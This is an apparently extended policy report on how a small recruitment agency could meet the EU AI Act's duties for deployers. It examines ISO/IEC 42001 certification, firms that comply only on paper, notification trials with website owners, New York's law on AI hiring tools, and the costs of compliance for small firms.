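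The law does not require the recruitment agency to adopt any of these standards. But they resemble the AI Act's duties for deployers, so the experience of firms that adopted them gives some indication of what small deployers will do. The main difference is that firms can refuse a standard if they are willing to lose the customers who want it.

### How a management-system standard works

All these standards use the same cycle. Management decides which parts of the organisation the system covers, writes a short policy and gives named people responsibility for carrying it out. Those people list what could go wrong, decide what to do about each risk, and keep records of what they did. In a planned internal audit, usually once a year, someone who does not do the work checks whether daily practice matches the written procedures. In the management review, the owner goes through the audit findings,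 complaints and incidents and decides what to change.

Under management-system standards, an organisation sets most of its own targets. ISO 9001 sets no limit on how many defective parts a factory may ship, and ISO 14001 contains no emission limits of its own. A recruitment agency could hold an ISO 9001 certificate and still place mediocre candidates, provided it measured its results and acted when they fell short of its targets.

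A firm can follow a standard without telling anyone. If it wants certification, which is an outside body's confirmation that it meets the standard, it pays a certification company to send an auditor, who first reads the firm's documents, then interviews staff and samples records. A shorter visit follows each year, and the firm must renew after three years. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers, but unaccredited companies can also sell certificates, which customers may not accept.

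### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of an organisation that only uses AI

The AI standard covers organisations that develop, provide or use AI, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page by the Estonian standards body EVS. The agency could therefore obtain a certificate without having built any AI. It would need a management system, which KPMG (2025) describes as a set of policies, processes and controls governing how an organisation designs, develops, deploys and uses AI.

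The main clauses repeat the cycle above and add an assessment of how each AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. The organisation must also write a "statement of applicability" that justifies including or excluding each of the 38 controls in an annex. Nine of these controls cover the life cycle of an AI system and five cover the data that go into it. Most of these 14 make sense only for a builder, so the agency could exclude them with a sentence each, but it would keep the controls on operation and event logs.

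| Part of the standard | What the agency would do | Nearest AI Act duty for a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | Write one page on permitted uses and who approves new ones | None |
| Roles, and a way to raise concerns | Name one person for staff to go to | Human oversight (Article 26) |
| Risk assessment | Rate each row of its inventory for likelihood and harm | None |
| Impact assessment | Reuse its data protection assessment and add effects on society | Article 27, which does not bind the agency |
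| Responsible use | Keep its page of rules from the supplier's instructions | Following instructions (Article 26) |
| Suppliers | File suppliers' answers about limits, bias tests and updates | Passing findings to the provider (Article 26) |
| Internal audit and management review | Set aside a day a year | None |

The standard is broader than Article 26 because it can cover the chatbot and the general assistant as well as the CV tool. It is also less strict, since the agency decides how much risk to accept. A certificate would show that the agency has a method for deciding how consultants supervise the CV tool, but an inspector could still find that the supervision does not meet the legal requirements.

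### Do certified firms do better?

The strongest study of the older standards, Levine and Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), compared firms that adopted ISO 9001 with similar firms that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment, payroll and average earnings grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not fall.

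To choose the pairs, the researchers used each firm's recorded characteristics to estimate how likely it was to adopt the standard, then matched firms with similar estimates. This is much better than comparing adopters with all other firms, because adopters are unusual. According to Levine and Toffel's online appendix, firms adopted ISO 9001 in only about 0.6% of the yearly observations behind these estimates.

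Matching cannot remove differences that leave no trace in the records, such as how well the owner runs the place. An invented example shows how much that could matter. Suppose the certificate does nothing at all, and 5% of well-run firms and 25% of badly run firms close within ten years. If 80% of adopters are well run but only 40% of their matched partners are, the closure rates will be

adopters: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%

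partners: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 25% = 17%

and the useless certificate will appear to cut closures almost in half. The true gap in management quality between the Californian pairs is unknown, and probably smaller than this, because firms with similar sizes and histories tend to be run in similar ways. Some of the benefit is likely to be real.

Certification may benefit a firm without improving its work. If a car maker buys only from certified suppliers, a certificate raises a small supplier's sales whether or not its procedures improve anything. That is a good reason for the supplier to pay for one, but the extra sales do nothing for the people AI rules are meant to protect. In the Californian study, the injury figures are the nearest equivalent to harm to job candidates, and they improved the least.

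Evidence on the other standards is weaker for small firms. Research on ISO 14001 relies heavily on industrial sites in a few countries, and many studies ask certified companies whether certification helped. There is little good evidence on whether ISO/IEC 27001 reduces security incidents at firms the size of the agency. Any effect would be hard to measure, since a firm of 12 may go years without an incident whether or not it follows the standard.

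### Paper compliance

Some firms have all the required documents without changing their daily practice, which is known as paper compliance. In *ISO 9000: Outside the Iron Cage* (2003), management researcher Olivier Boiral studied how managers and employees in certified organisations saw the quality standard and resisted it. He notes that managers often have to adopt it without really knowing what it requires or what it will mean for their staff.

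*Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007), a later study of environmental management, examined nine certified Canadian organisations and found that adoption tended to produce "ceremonial behaviour" meant to show conformity on the surface. Nine cases are too few to establish how common this is, but they do show that the problem can persist despite external audits.

Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared facilities with ISO 14001 certificates by how thoroughly they had implemented the standard. In Ferron Vilchez's (2016) summary, firms that had put little time or money into maintaining their systems did not have significantly different environmental results from firms without the standard. This does not prove that certification had no effect on them, and facilities that implement the standard thoroughly may have been cleaner to begin with. Still, if a certificate reliably changed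 behaviour by itself, the weak implementers should have done better than firms without one.

This also helps to explain why studies of certification disagree. If half of certified factories change nothing and the other half cut their pollution by 10%, a study comparing all certified factories with uncertified ones would show a cut of only 5%. A sample with more factories that comply only on paper might show none. Ferron Vilchez therefore treats symbolic adoption as a third choice for managers, alongside adopting the standard and ignoring it.

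The motive for adopting a standard probably matters too. *ISO 9000: integration rationales and organizational impacts* (Boiral and Roy, 2007) sorts certified organisations by motive into four types: quality enthusiasts, ISO integrators, ritual integrators and dissidents. An owner who wanted better procedures has more reason to keep them up after the auditor leaves than one who only needed the certificate for a tender.

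Small firms could meet AI duties on paper in the same way. The agency could easily appoint a senior consultant as overseer of the CV tool, write a procedure for overruling scores and have everyone sign it, while consultants went on calling the tool's top 20 candidates. An auditor who spends two days in the office and sees mostly documents might not notice. Paper compliance would, if anything, be easier with AI than with pollution, because an inspector can sample a river, but the vacancy file doesn't show whether a consultant thought about a score before accepting it.

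### Why small firms adopt, and who passes the work to them

Small firms often adopt a management-system standard because a large customer demands it. Around 2000, Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certification by set dates. A machine shop with 30 workers could decline, but it would lose its main customer.

Firms also use standards for reasons other than customer demand. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* describes a survey of 861 users of standards, most of them small or medium-sized and European. Quality and safety were the main drivers, and regulation and supplier requirements were continuing reasons for daily use. But the survey covers standards of every kind, including technical ones for products, and people who answer a survey about standards are probably keener on them than most, so it offers little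 evidence about why a reluctant firm pays for a certificate.

Companies have begun to face market pressure over AI, according to IT Brief Australia's coverage of a new accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 audits. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, promotes certification as an early-mover advantage because few organisations have it. That could equally mean that few customers ask for it yet.

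The standard can itself spread demand for certification, because one of its 38 controls requires a certified organisation to have a process for making sure that what it buys from suppliers fits its own approach to responsible AI. Suppose one of the agency's clients, an insurer with 3,000 staff, becomes certified. It then has a reason to ask how the agency ranks candidates, although the AI Act gives the insurer no duties for a tool it does not use. A short list of questions would satisfy the control, but a purchasing department that handles thousands of suppliers may find it simpler to demand a certificate from all of them.

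In this way a small firm can take on duties that the law does not impose on it. The agency bought its CV tool in 2025, so it may be exempt from Article 26 until the tool's design changes, but it would still have to comply from 2027 if the insurer's contract required it. Answering client questionnaires can also take longer than the agency's main routine tasks, which take an estimated 31 hours a year after the first year. If 15 clients each send a different questionnaire and each takes three hours, the agency spends 45 hours a year on answers.

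The EU has tried to limit the data that large companies request from smaller suppliers for sustainability reports. A 2022 directive required large companies to report on their supply chains, and suppliers with no reporting duty of their own began to receive long requests for data. Amendments adopted in early 2026 allow suppliers with up to 1,000 employees to refuse data requests made for these reports if the requests go beyond a voluntary reporting standard designed for smaller companies.

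The cap covers only information for sustainability reports, so a customer can still ask for more for another purpose, and a supplier that depends on one customer will hesitate to use its right to refuse. The rule is too new for anyone to know whether questionnaires have become shorter. Even so, it gives a small supplier a neutral document to cite, and the AI Act has no equivalent.

### Certificates, prices and European standards

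Only a minority of firms are certified, even after decades. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) counts 1,611,729 valid ISO 9001 certificates worldwide at the end of 2025 and 739,390 for ISO 14001. Global STD's *Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025) gives a 2024 figure of 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. The EU alone has roughly 26 million small and medium-sized enterprises, so even if every ISO 9001 certificate in the world belonged to a different one of them, about 94% would have none.

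The 2025 survey covered ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time. Among companies with a commercial interest, ISMS.online estimated that fewer than 500 organisations were certified in early 2026, and NovelVista, a training company, cited about 350 for the middle of the year, an estimate from industry compilations rather than an official count. Both figures are very small given that 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, according to EVS.

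Checking a certificate can be difficult. BSI, the British certifier, announced in November 2025 that it was the first body accredited in both Britain and the Netherlands to certify against ISO/IEC 42001. Nine months later, Tesseract Academy (2026) searched the British accreditation body's public register, which lists 2,921 organisations, and found no mention of 42001. A client should also check what a certificate covers. TÜV Rheinland (2026) certified the Japanese company Uniadex for developing and operating one internal generative AI application, so the certificate does not cover any other AI the company uses.

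Certifiers usually quote a price for each client, but audit time gives a rough idea of the cost. Under long-standing accreditation tables, a first ISO 9001 audit starts at 2.5 auditor-days for a firm of 11 to 15 people and 14 days for one of about 1,200. The small firm gets about 18 times as much auditing per employee. A first ISO/IEC 27001 audit of the small firm starts at about six days.

At an assumed €1,200 a day, the first audit would cost the agency €3,000 for ISO 9001 or €7,200 for ISO/IEC 27001. Each of the two yearly visits that follow takes about a third as long, so the three-year totals are €5,000 and €12,000. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit probably costs closer to the higher figure, because that standard, like ISO/IEC 27001, has a long list of controls. It also needs auditors who understand AI, for whom ISO (2025) has published separate requirements. For a firm with an annual turnover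 of €1.5 million, €12,000 is 0.27% of turnover over the three years. Staff time and a consultant, if the agency hires one, could easily cost more than the audits.

ISO has written handbooks to help small firms with several of its older standards. Much of the available advice on ISO/IEC 42001 comes from consultancies and certifiers. KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026), for example, is a general overview of the standard and how to implement it. The standard's own annex of guidance on each control is more useful to an office manager, but the agency has to buy the standard to read it.

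An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will not prove compliance with the AI Act. The European version of the standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, came out in March, according to iTeh Standards' *March 2026* (2026). It will create a legal presumption of compliance only if the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard. ISMS.online calls it the leading candidate for the Act's harmonised standards. European standards bodies have also been working on a separate quality-management standard for providers of high-risk systems.

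Shimpo (新保) points out in *AI 規正論 2.0*, a paper in a Japanese government journal, that the harmonised standards are late. The delay was one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, and it affects small deployers mainly through their suppliers. The presumption in Article 40 covers the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of general-purpose model providers, so even following a finished harmonised standard would not give the agency a presumption that it meets Article 26. Cheaper kinds of proof may eventually appear. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) is developing conformity assessment methods that include self-assessment.

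### What the agency can use without a certificate

The agency can use the parts of ISO/IEC 42001 that help it and leave the rest. It already needs an inventory, training, instructions, logs and a complaints procedure for legal or practical reasons. The standard adds a policy, a risk rating for each use, an internal audit and a management review. We estimate two hours for the policy, three for the ratings, four for the audit and four for the review, which takes the owner and office manager two hours each. This raises the first-year total from 77 hours to 90.

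A 12-person office can skip the statement of applicability, which mainly helps an outside auditor, and any written procedure for matters its staff can settle by talking. A small school or charity could do the same.

The audit is the part most worth copying because it is the most likely to expose compliance that exists only on paper. The bookkeeper, who does not use the CV tool, picks five closed vacancies at random. For each one she checks whether the consultant recorded the criteria, read the ten random CVs from below the cut-off and wrote down whom to call before opening the ranking. If consultants had skipped these steps in 30% of vacancies, she would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of picking at least one of them. She then asks a consultant to show her a score that somebody overruled. If nobody can find one from the whole year, either the tool is very accurate or the consultants have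 stopped checking its scores, and the owner should find out which.

The owner can send the policy and a summary of the latest audit to any client with questions about AI, instead of writing 15 separate sets of answers. If a client still insists on a certificate, the agency can compare the cost of the audits and its staff time with the profit from that client. A contract that earns the agency €2,000 a year would not cover even the audits.

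## Why do small organisations fail to comply with rules about tools they did not build?

The agency can refuse a client who insists on a certificate, but it must obey the law. Small organisations still break rules about tools they didn't build, often without knowing it. The best evidence comes from Google Analytics, a free service that counts visitors to a website. Its users were in much the same position as AI deployers. They relied on another company's product, and few had checked an important setting for which they were legally responsible.

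### A setting that few owners had checked

A website owner installs Google Analytics by pasting a short script into the site. In the version used until 2023, the script sent Google each visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Google stored the full address unless the owner had switched on "IP anonymisation", which deleted the last part before storage. The setting was off by default, and switching it on usually took one line of code.

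German data protection authorities considered leaving the setting off a breach of the GDPR, and a court in Dresden ruled against an owner who had done so. Both the authorities and Google held the owners responsible.

Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, scanned about 1.3 million German websites and found a misconfigured privacy setting on 12.7% of them. They admit that the setting did little for visitors' privacy in practice, but they chose it because a computer could detect the fault from outside with certainty, the owner could fix it, and nobody had a reason to leave it unfixed. This makes it a good case for distinguishing owners who don't know about a problem from those who refuse to fix it.

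In July 2019 they began a randomised trial with 4,754 of the faulty sites, run by 4,594 owners. They left out public bodies, which were not subject to GDPR fines. A control group received nothing. The other owners received one of 18 versions of a message, which differed in medium, sender and argument and all linked to a free tool for checking the site. The table shows how many owners had fixed the fault about a month later, just before the researchers sent a reminder.

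| Message | Share of owners who had fixed the fault |
|---|---|
| Sent as a letter | 44% |
| Sent as an email | 34% |
| From law researchers | 45% |
| From a private citizen | 40% |
| From computer scientists | 39% |
| Argument: breach of the GDPR, with possible fines | 50% |
| Argument: breach of the GDPR | 43% |
| Argument: harm to visitors' privacy | 30% |
| No message | 7% |

A month after the reminder, 56.6% of the notified owners had fixed their sites, compared with 9.2% of the control group. A letter from the law researchers that mentioned fines worked best, with 76.3% of its recipients fixing their sites, compared with 33.9% for an email from the computer scientists about privacy. Seven months later, only 3.5% of the repaired sites had the fault again.

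Owners rated the private citizen as the least trustworthy sender, but the citizen's messages worked about as well as the computer scientists'. Maass and colleagues suggest that owners considered whether the sender could and would cause them trouble, and that a stranger quoting the law seemed more likely to do so than a computer science department. They did not collect data that could test this explanation.

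Of the owners who answered a survey afterwards, 80.5% knew that their site had used Google Analytics and 58.9% had heard of the setting, but only 12.7% had known that their own site lacked it. Owners who had knowingly ignored the rule were probably less willing to answer, so the true figure may be higher. Even so, most of these owners do not seem to have knowingly taken a risk. More than a third of those who became compliant removed Google Analytics, and some said that they had not looked at its statistics for years.

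### What the owners wrote back

During the trial, owners sent the researchers 1,043 emails, letters and phone messages. In *How Website Owners Face Privacy Issues*, Stöver, Gerber and colleagues sorted these messages by the reasons owners gave for the fault.

The most common explanation was that owners had tried to switch on the setting but made a mistake in the code, such as using the wrong capital letters or placing the command after the line that sent the data. Nothing on the page looked different, so they believed they had complied.

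Some website owners didn't know that Google Analytics was on their site, because it had come with a template or somebody else had built the site. One had built the site with their son and had never heard of Google Analytics.

Some owners knew the rule but thought somebody else had to follow it. One caller insisted that Google anonymised addresses in the EU automatically. Many expected their web agency to deal with legal problems, even if they had paid it only to build the site. A few had asked a specialist, such as a data protection officer, to check the site, but the specialist had missed the fault. Other sites had been abandoned, including one whose owner described it as up to date "as of 2012".

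Stöver and colleagues give no counts because the people who wrote in were not typical. Owners with weak technical skills had more reason to ask for help, and some owners may have said "I tried but it didn't work" as an excuse.

They describe three typical owners. The hobbyist has free time and cares about visitors' privacy but has no technical skill and no money for a professional. The self-employed person has some money but no time, and assumes that the web agency or Google has taken care of the legal requirements. The employee of a large organisation knows about the problem and has access to experts, but has to wait for several managers to approve the change. The recruitment agency's owner would be closest to the self-employed person. A letter explaining the code would not help that owner much, but a letter saying "this is your responsibility, please forward it to your web studio" might.

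### Campaigns that achieved little

Other researchers have had far less success with notifications. In *Comparing Large-Scale Privacy and Security Notifications*, Utz, Michels and colleagues sent automated emails in November 2021 to the operators of about 127,000 sites in the EU. Most of the sites had privacy faults, such as a missing privacy policy or advertising cookies set without consent. A week later, the share of sites that still had a given privacy fault was at most 1.4 percentage points lower among the notified sites than in the control group. Warnings about fines made no measurable difference.

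Part of the explanation is that many of the emails didn't arrive. For 44.5% of the sites, no mail server accepted any message. Utz and colleagues also wrote in English to owners in many countries and disclosed that the emails were part of a study. Maass and colleagues had looked up every address by hand, written in German and concealed the experiment. A threatened fine probably works only if the owner reads the message and believes that somebody might impose the fine.

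Utz and colleagues also found that about a fifth of the 74 owners who completed a survey about a privacy fault believed that the GDPR did not cover their website. Some said that they processed no personal data, although a server that stores IP addresses even briefly does so. AI deployers could easily make the same mistake, for example by assuming that the AI Act applies only to technology companies.

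Kriecherbauer, Schwank and colleagues (2024), in *Is Personalization Worth It?*, emailed 79 German sports and fitness blogs that loaded Google Analytics before visitors had consented. The emails appeared to come from an ordinary reader and did not mention the law. After two months, 19% of them had fixed the problem, compared with 10% of a control group. With so few blogs, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Emails that mentioned the blogger's latest article worked no better than generic ones.

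Five of these owners replied that their site loaded Google Analytics only after consent. The researchers explained that this was wrong and sent a link to the free checking tool, but none of the five fixed the site. Some owners therefore fail to act even when they have the facts and can verify them. The emails may have failed partly because, unlike the successful letters, they gave owners no reason to expect consequences.

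### The change that ended the fault

In 2023, Google replaced the old version of Google Analytics with Google Analytics 4, which does not store IP addresses. Website owners no longer had to remember a setting, and the fault in the German trial disappeared without any of them having to read a letter or edit code.

Maass and colleagues found the fault on about 162,000 sites. If they had written to all the owners and had the same success as in the trial, about 70,000 sites would still have had the fault.

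Two smaller cases support the same conclusion. The trial sample included 22 sites on WordPress.com's free plan, where the company had installed Google Analytics and the owners could not change it. WordPress.com corrected all 22 centrally after one notified owner got in touch. Midway through Utz and colleagues' campaign, the number of sites with cookie faults fell steeply overnight because a Twitter cookie had stopped appearing on sites that used Twitter's content. This coincided with an update to Twitter's platform.

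But Google's change fixed only that fault. Owners must still make sure that Google Analytics waits for the visitor's consent. In spring 2023, at least 119 of the 305 sports blogs that Kriecherbauer and colleagues found loaded the tool before the visitor consented. The researchers also note that the new version still logs personal data. A default can replace the owner's effort only where the right setting is the same for every customer. The supplier of the agency's CV tool could switch on six months of log storage for all of its customers, but it can't decide whether a consultant reads the CVs below the top 20.

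### New York's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for sex and race bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The law places no duties on the companies that sell the tools, because the city can regulate employers within its borders but not a software company in another state.

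For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for these documents on the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The final count was 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The law also covers employment agencies like the one in our example, but the researchers found no audits from any.

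These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because the employer largely decides whether the law applies. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two firms can therefore use the same software and have different duties. If consultants say they give a CV score the same weight as a phone interview, their firm is exempt, and nobody outside the firm can tell whether they do. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

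Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law. The employer may not use a tool the law covers, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may also be waiting for an auditor, or it may have kept its audit private or posted it where nobody finds it.

Some evidence suggests that employers hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below the regulators' 80% rule of thumb. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law does not require a tool to pass any threshold, so publishing a poor result is legal. But publishing one gives rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination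 claim, which could cost more than the city's fine, so a lawyer might reasonably advise against it.

Most employers in the sample were not small. The researchers started from companies that had hired Cornell University graduates and from a list of the top 100 internship providers. Many of these have lawyers and personnel departments, so ignorance of the rules is a less likely explanation for them than for a 12-person agency. The study is therefore better evidence of how well-advised employers use a loophole than of why small ones fail to comply.

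A later, broader search had similar results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. The city keeps no public register, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

### How likely was a fine?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective in the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones.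 The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

Some rough arithmetic shows what this means for an employer who ignores the law. Suppose that 5,000 employers use tools covered by the law and that an audit costs each of them $10,000 a year. Both figures are invented. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year. The department checked 16 companies a year and caught about one problem in 17, so the expected fine for an employer with one violation would be

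16/5,000 × 1/17 × $547,500 ≈ $100 a year.

If the department had caught every problem at the companies it checked, the expected fine would still have been only about $1,750. For the expected fine to exceed the cost of an audit, the department would also have had to check more than 90 employers a year instead of 16.

The odds may now be changing. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff under a new commissioner, and advises businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement generally. It is uncertain how much of this effort will go into hiring tools.

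### Matching the remedy to the cause

Most of the website owners using Google Analytics did not know that they were breaking the rule, but some of the New York employers probably knew. The website setting was also free and revealed nothing embarrassing, whereas a bias audit costs money and can produce evidence against the firm that pays for it. The AI Act's deployer duties include both kinds of requirement. Telling candidates about the CV tool resembles changing the website setting, but reporting that the tool may discriminate against women is closer to the bias audit.

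The table lists the causes, with an invented example of each at the agency. It adds lack of time, which the website owners also mentioned.

| Cause | At the agency | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing that the rule applies | The owner thinks that the AI Act is for companies that build AI | A letter from the authority that names the duty |
| Not knowing what the tool does | An update adds ranking to the candidate database | Direct notice from the supplier, with the feature off until someone turns it on |
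| Relying on an agency or supplier | The owner assumes that the web studio handles the legal side | A written list of who does what |
| No skill | The office manager can't tell whether a setting has worked | Safe defaults, and a tool or person that can confirm the result |
| No time | The owner plans to deal with it after the busy season | A deadline and a reminder |
| A bet on not being caught | The owner decides that nobody will look | More checks, and lenient treatment of problems a firm reports itself |

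Some small organisations fail to comply because they don't know the rule. A letter is an inexpensive and effective remedy, provided it comes from somebody with authority and concerns a specific fault. An authority could search job advertisements for agencies that appear to rank candidates with software but do not say so, and write to them. It couldn't check human oversight this way, because that isn't visible from outside. The law also has to be clear enough that the recipient can't easily argue that it doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues recommend defining the scope by what a tool does, so that any software that scores or ranks applicants is covered, whatever the employer says about how it uses the result. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI come closer to this than New York's rules do.

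Small organisations can fail to comply because they don't know the tool and rely on others. The owner can't act on something that only the supplier or web studio knows. Writing to the supplier is more efficient than writing to its customers, since one web studio may look after 200 small firms. In the German survey, 30.9% of the owners who had solved the problem said they had asked their outside provider to do it. The provider could presumably have done it earlier if somebody had told the firm that its contract covered the job.

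Some owners lack the skill to make the repair, and threatening them does little good. Stöver and colleagues describe hobbyists who ignored the problem because they felt helpless, or who took down their whole site. In the trial, 204 owners asked for help, and some offered the researchers their passwords. Nearly half of the notified owners used the checking tool, but every message included the link, so the trial can't show how many repairs the tool caused. Owners whose first attempt fails especially need a way to find that out.

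Small organisations may fail to comply because they lack time. The share of notified owners who had fixed their sites rose from 41.2% before the reminder to 56.6% after it. Some of them would have done so anyway, but in the control group only about 2% of the sites still faulty in early August had changed by the end of the study.

The agency could make a similar calculation in the EU. Its first year of paperwork takes an estimated 77 hours, or €3,080 at an assumed €40 an hour. Its maximum fine under Article 26 is €45,000, so skipping the work would save money unless the chance of the full fine were above about 7% a year. A small firm's chance of a random inspection is probably far lower than that, although a complaint from a rejected candidate could also prompt an inspection. Raising the fine would be hard to justify for a firm of 12 and would mainly frighten owners who already try to comply.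 More checks, including short advisory visits, would make violations more likely to be found without raising the fine.

Even with inspections, owners would still have a reason to keep quiet about bad results. If the agency's shared list contains signs that the CV tool marks down women who took parental leave, the owner has created evidence that a candidate could use in court. An owner who expects to be punished for such a list may decide not to keep one. Authorities could promise not to fine a small deployer that finds a problem, stops using the tool and reports it promptly. But that promise would not bind a court hearing a candidate's claim, so owners would still have the fear of lawsuits that may have kept New York's audits private.

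## When do compliance costs push small firms out of a market?

Owners who fear fines and lawsuits can also avoid them by giving up whatever the rule covers. Economists call this market exit, which can mean closing the business, withdrawing a product or stopping an activity. The usual explanation for why small firms leave first is fixed compliance costs, which do not shrink with the size of the organisation. One example is the time it takes to read the AI Act.

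Suppose a rule costs every firm €6,000 a year. That is 1% of a turnover of €600,000 and 0.01% of a turnover of €60 million. If both firms earn a profit of 5% of turnover before this cost, the rule costs the small firm 20% of its €30,000 profit and the large firm 0.2% of its €3 million. If they earn only 1%, the cost equals the small firm's whole profit.

### Do small firms really pay more?

In the United States, the smallest firms seem to spend a smaller share of their wage bill on compliance than medium-sized firms. Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* estimates the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for regulatory tasks, using a survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 and a database of the tasks in each occupation. The share rises with size up to about 500 employees and then falls. At its peak, it is about 47% higher than in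 the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest.

A draft of the same paper by Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) puts the average at 1.34% of wages on the narrowest definition and 3.33% on one that includes tax compliance. It also explains the shape of the curve. Firms with more than 500 employees can hire specialists and spread their cost, as the fixed-cost argument predicts. Below 500, many US rules exempt small firms or have lighter requirements for them. The researchers found no evidence that differences in enforcement explain the pattern.

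Compliance costs for small firms look low partly because legislators have already made allowances for them. Article 26 of the AI Act makes almost no such allowances, so its costs should come closer to the simple pattern in which a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue.

The method probably understates small firms' compliance costs because it leaves out outside advisers and the one-off cost of learning a new rule. In surveys cited in the draft, advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a firm with no specialist of its own presumably relies on them more. The method also assigns tasks by occupation, so it would miss much of the time an owner spends on forms in the evening. An older study cited in the draft found that paperwork and tax compliance cost the smallest firms about twice as much, relative to turnover, as the largest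 firms.

### The apps that left Google's store

The GDPR gives small firms few exemptions, so it is a closer comparison. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million Android apps in the Google Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Over a third of the available apps left when the law took effect in May 2018, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

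The researchers expected the law to affect existing and planned apps differently. The developer of an existing app knows what it earns. If it earns €500 a year and compliance would cost €800, the developer removes it, and few people notice. The developer of a planned app has to guess what it will earn and often guesses wrong, so higher costs also stop some apps that would have become popular. The data fit this prediction, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimate that the law would eventually reduce the value users get from apps by 32%.

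Researchers at the University of Oxford argue that Google removed many of these apps itself. In December 2017 the company announced that apps would have to work with newer versions of Android, then began its first large purge of outdated ones. Its store lost 116,654 apps on 29 March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied, and another half a million by the end of April. It then lost none for a month, and about 750,000 more between 19 May and October. Downloads rose by about 16% from the end of 2017 to the end of 2018, and Europe brought in less than 18% of the store's revenue. Apple's store, which European users could also reach, shrank only from 2.03 to 1.96 million apps in the quarter after the GDPR took effect.

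Thousands of developers are unlikely to have removed their apps on the same day in March, so Google seems to have caused the early losses. Those losses make up almost half of the year's decline in the Oxford figures. The objection based on the comparison with Apple is weaker. Apple charges developers $99 a year, whereas Google charges $25 once, so developers had probably already removed from Apple's store many apps that earned too little to be worth a new expense.

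A firm that earns little of its revenue in Europe may still respond strongly to EU rules. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) found in *Privacy & market concentration* that, under the GDPR, websites with a small share of EU visitors cut more of their outside technology suppliers than websites with a large share did. They suspect this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue.

The best evidence that the law drove out some apps is an October 2019 survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Google's purge can't explain those answers, although some developers may have blamed the law when they had lost interest in an app. The survey also missed developers who had given up altogether. It supports a real effect, but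 one in seven developers removing at least one app is far short of a third of all apps disappearing.

*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites the app paper as an example of industry-supported research. The app paper acknowledges funding from the German state of Baden-Württemberg.

App developers are more like the company that built the recruitment agency's CV tool than like the agency itself, so the study is mainly a warning about the supply of tools. If the AI Act's costs lead small software companies to withdraw their products, the agency will have fewer to choose from.

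### Firms that stayed in business

Most firms covered by the GDPR neither closed nor withdrew anything, and for them the question is how much the law cost. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares EU firms with similar American ones, using a large cloud-computing company's records from 2015 to 2021. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms stored about 26% less data and did about 15% less computing than the American firms.

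The researchers used these changes to work out how much more expensive data must have become for firms to behave this way. In the version revised in February 2026, the average increase is 22.4%, with 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms in each industry and about 14% for the largest fifth. Total production costs rose far less, by 0.62% in software, 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing, because data is a small part of what most firms buy.

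An agency with yearly costs of €1.4 million would pay about €2,240 more at the services rate. At an assumed €40 an hour, its AI paperwork would cost €3,080 in the first year (0.22% of its costs) and €1,240 in later years (0.09%), and none of these amounts would put a healthy firm out of business.

These estimates cover only firms that used the cloud both before and after the GDPR, so they would miss any firm that the law put out of business. They also leave out one-off costs. One of the researchers works at Microsoft, which sells cloud services.

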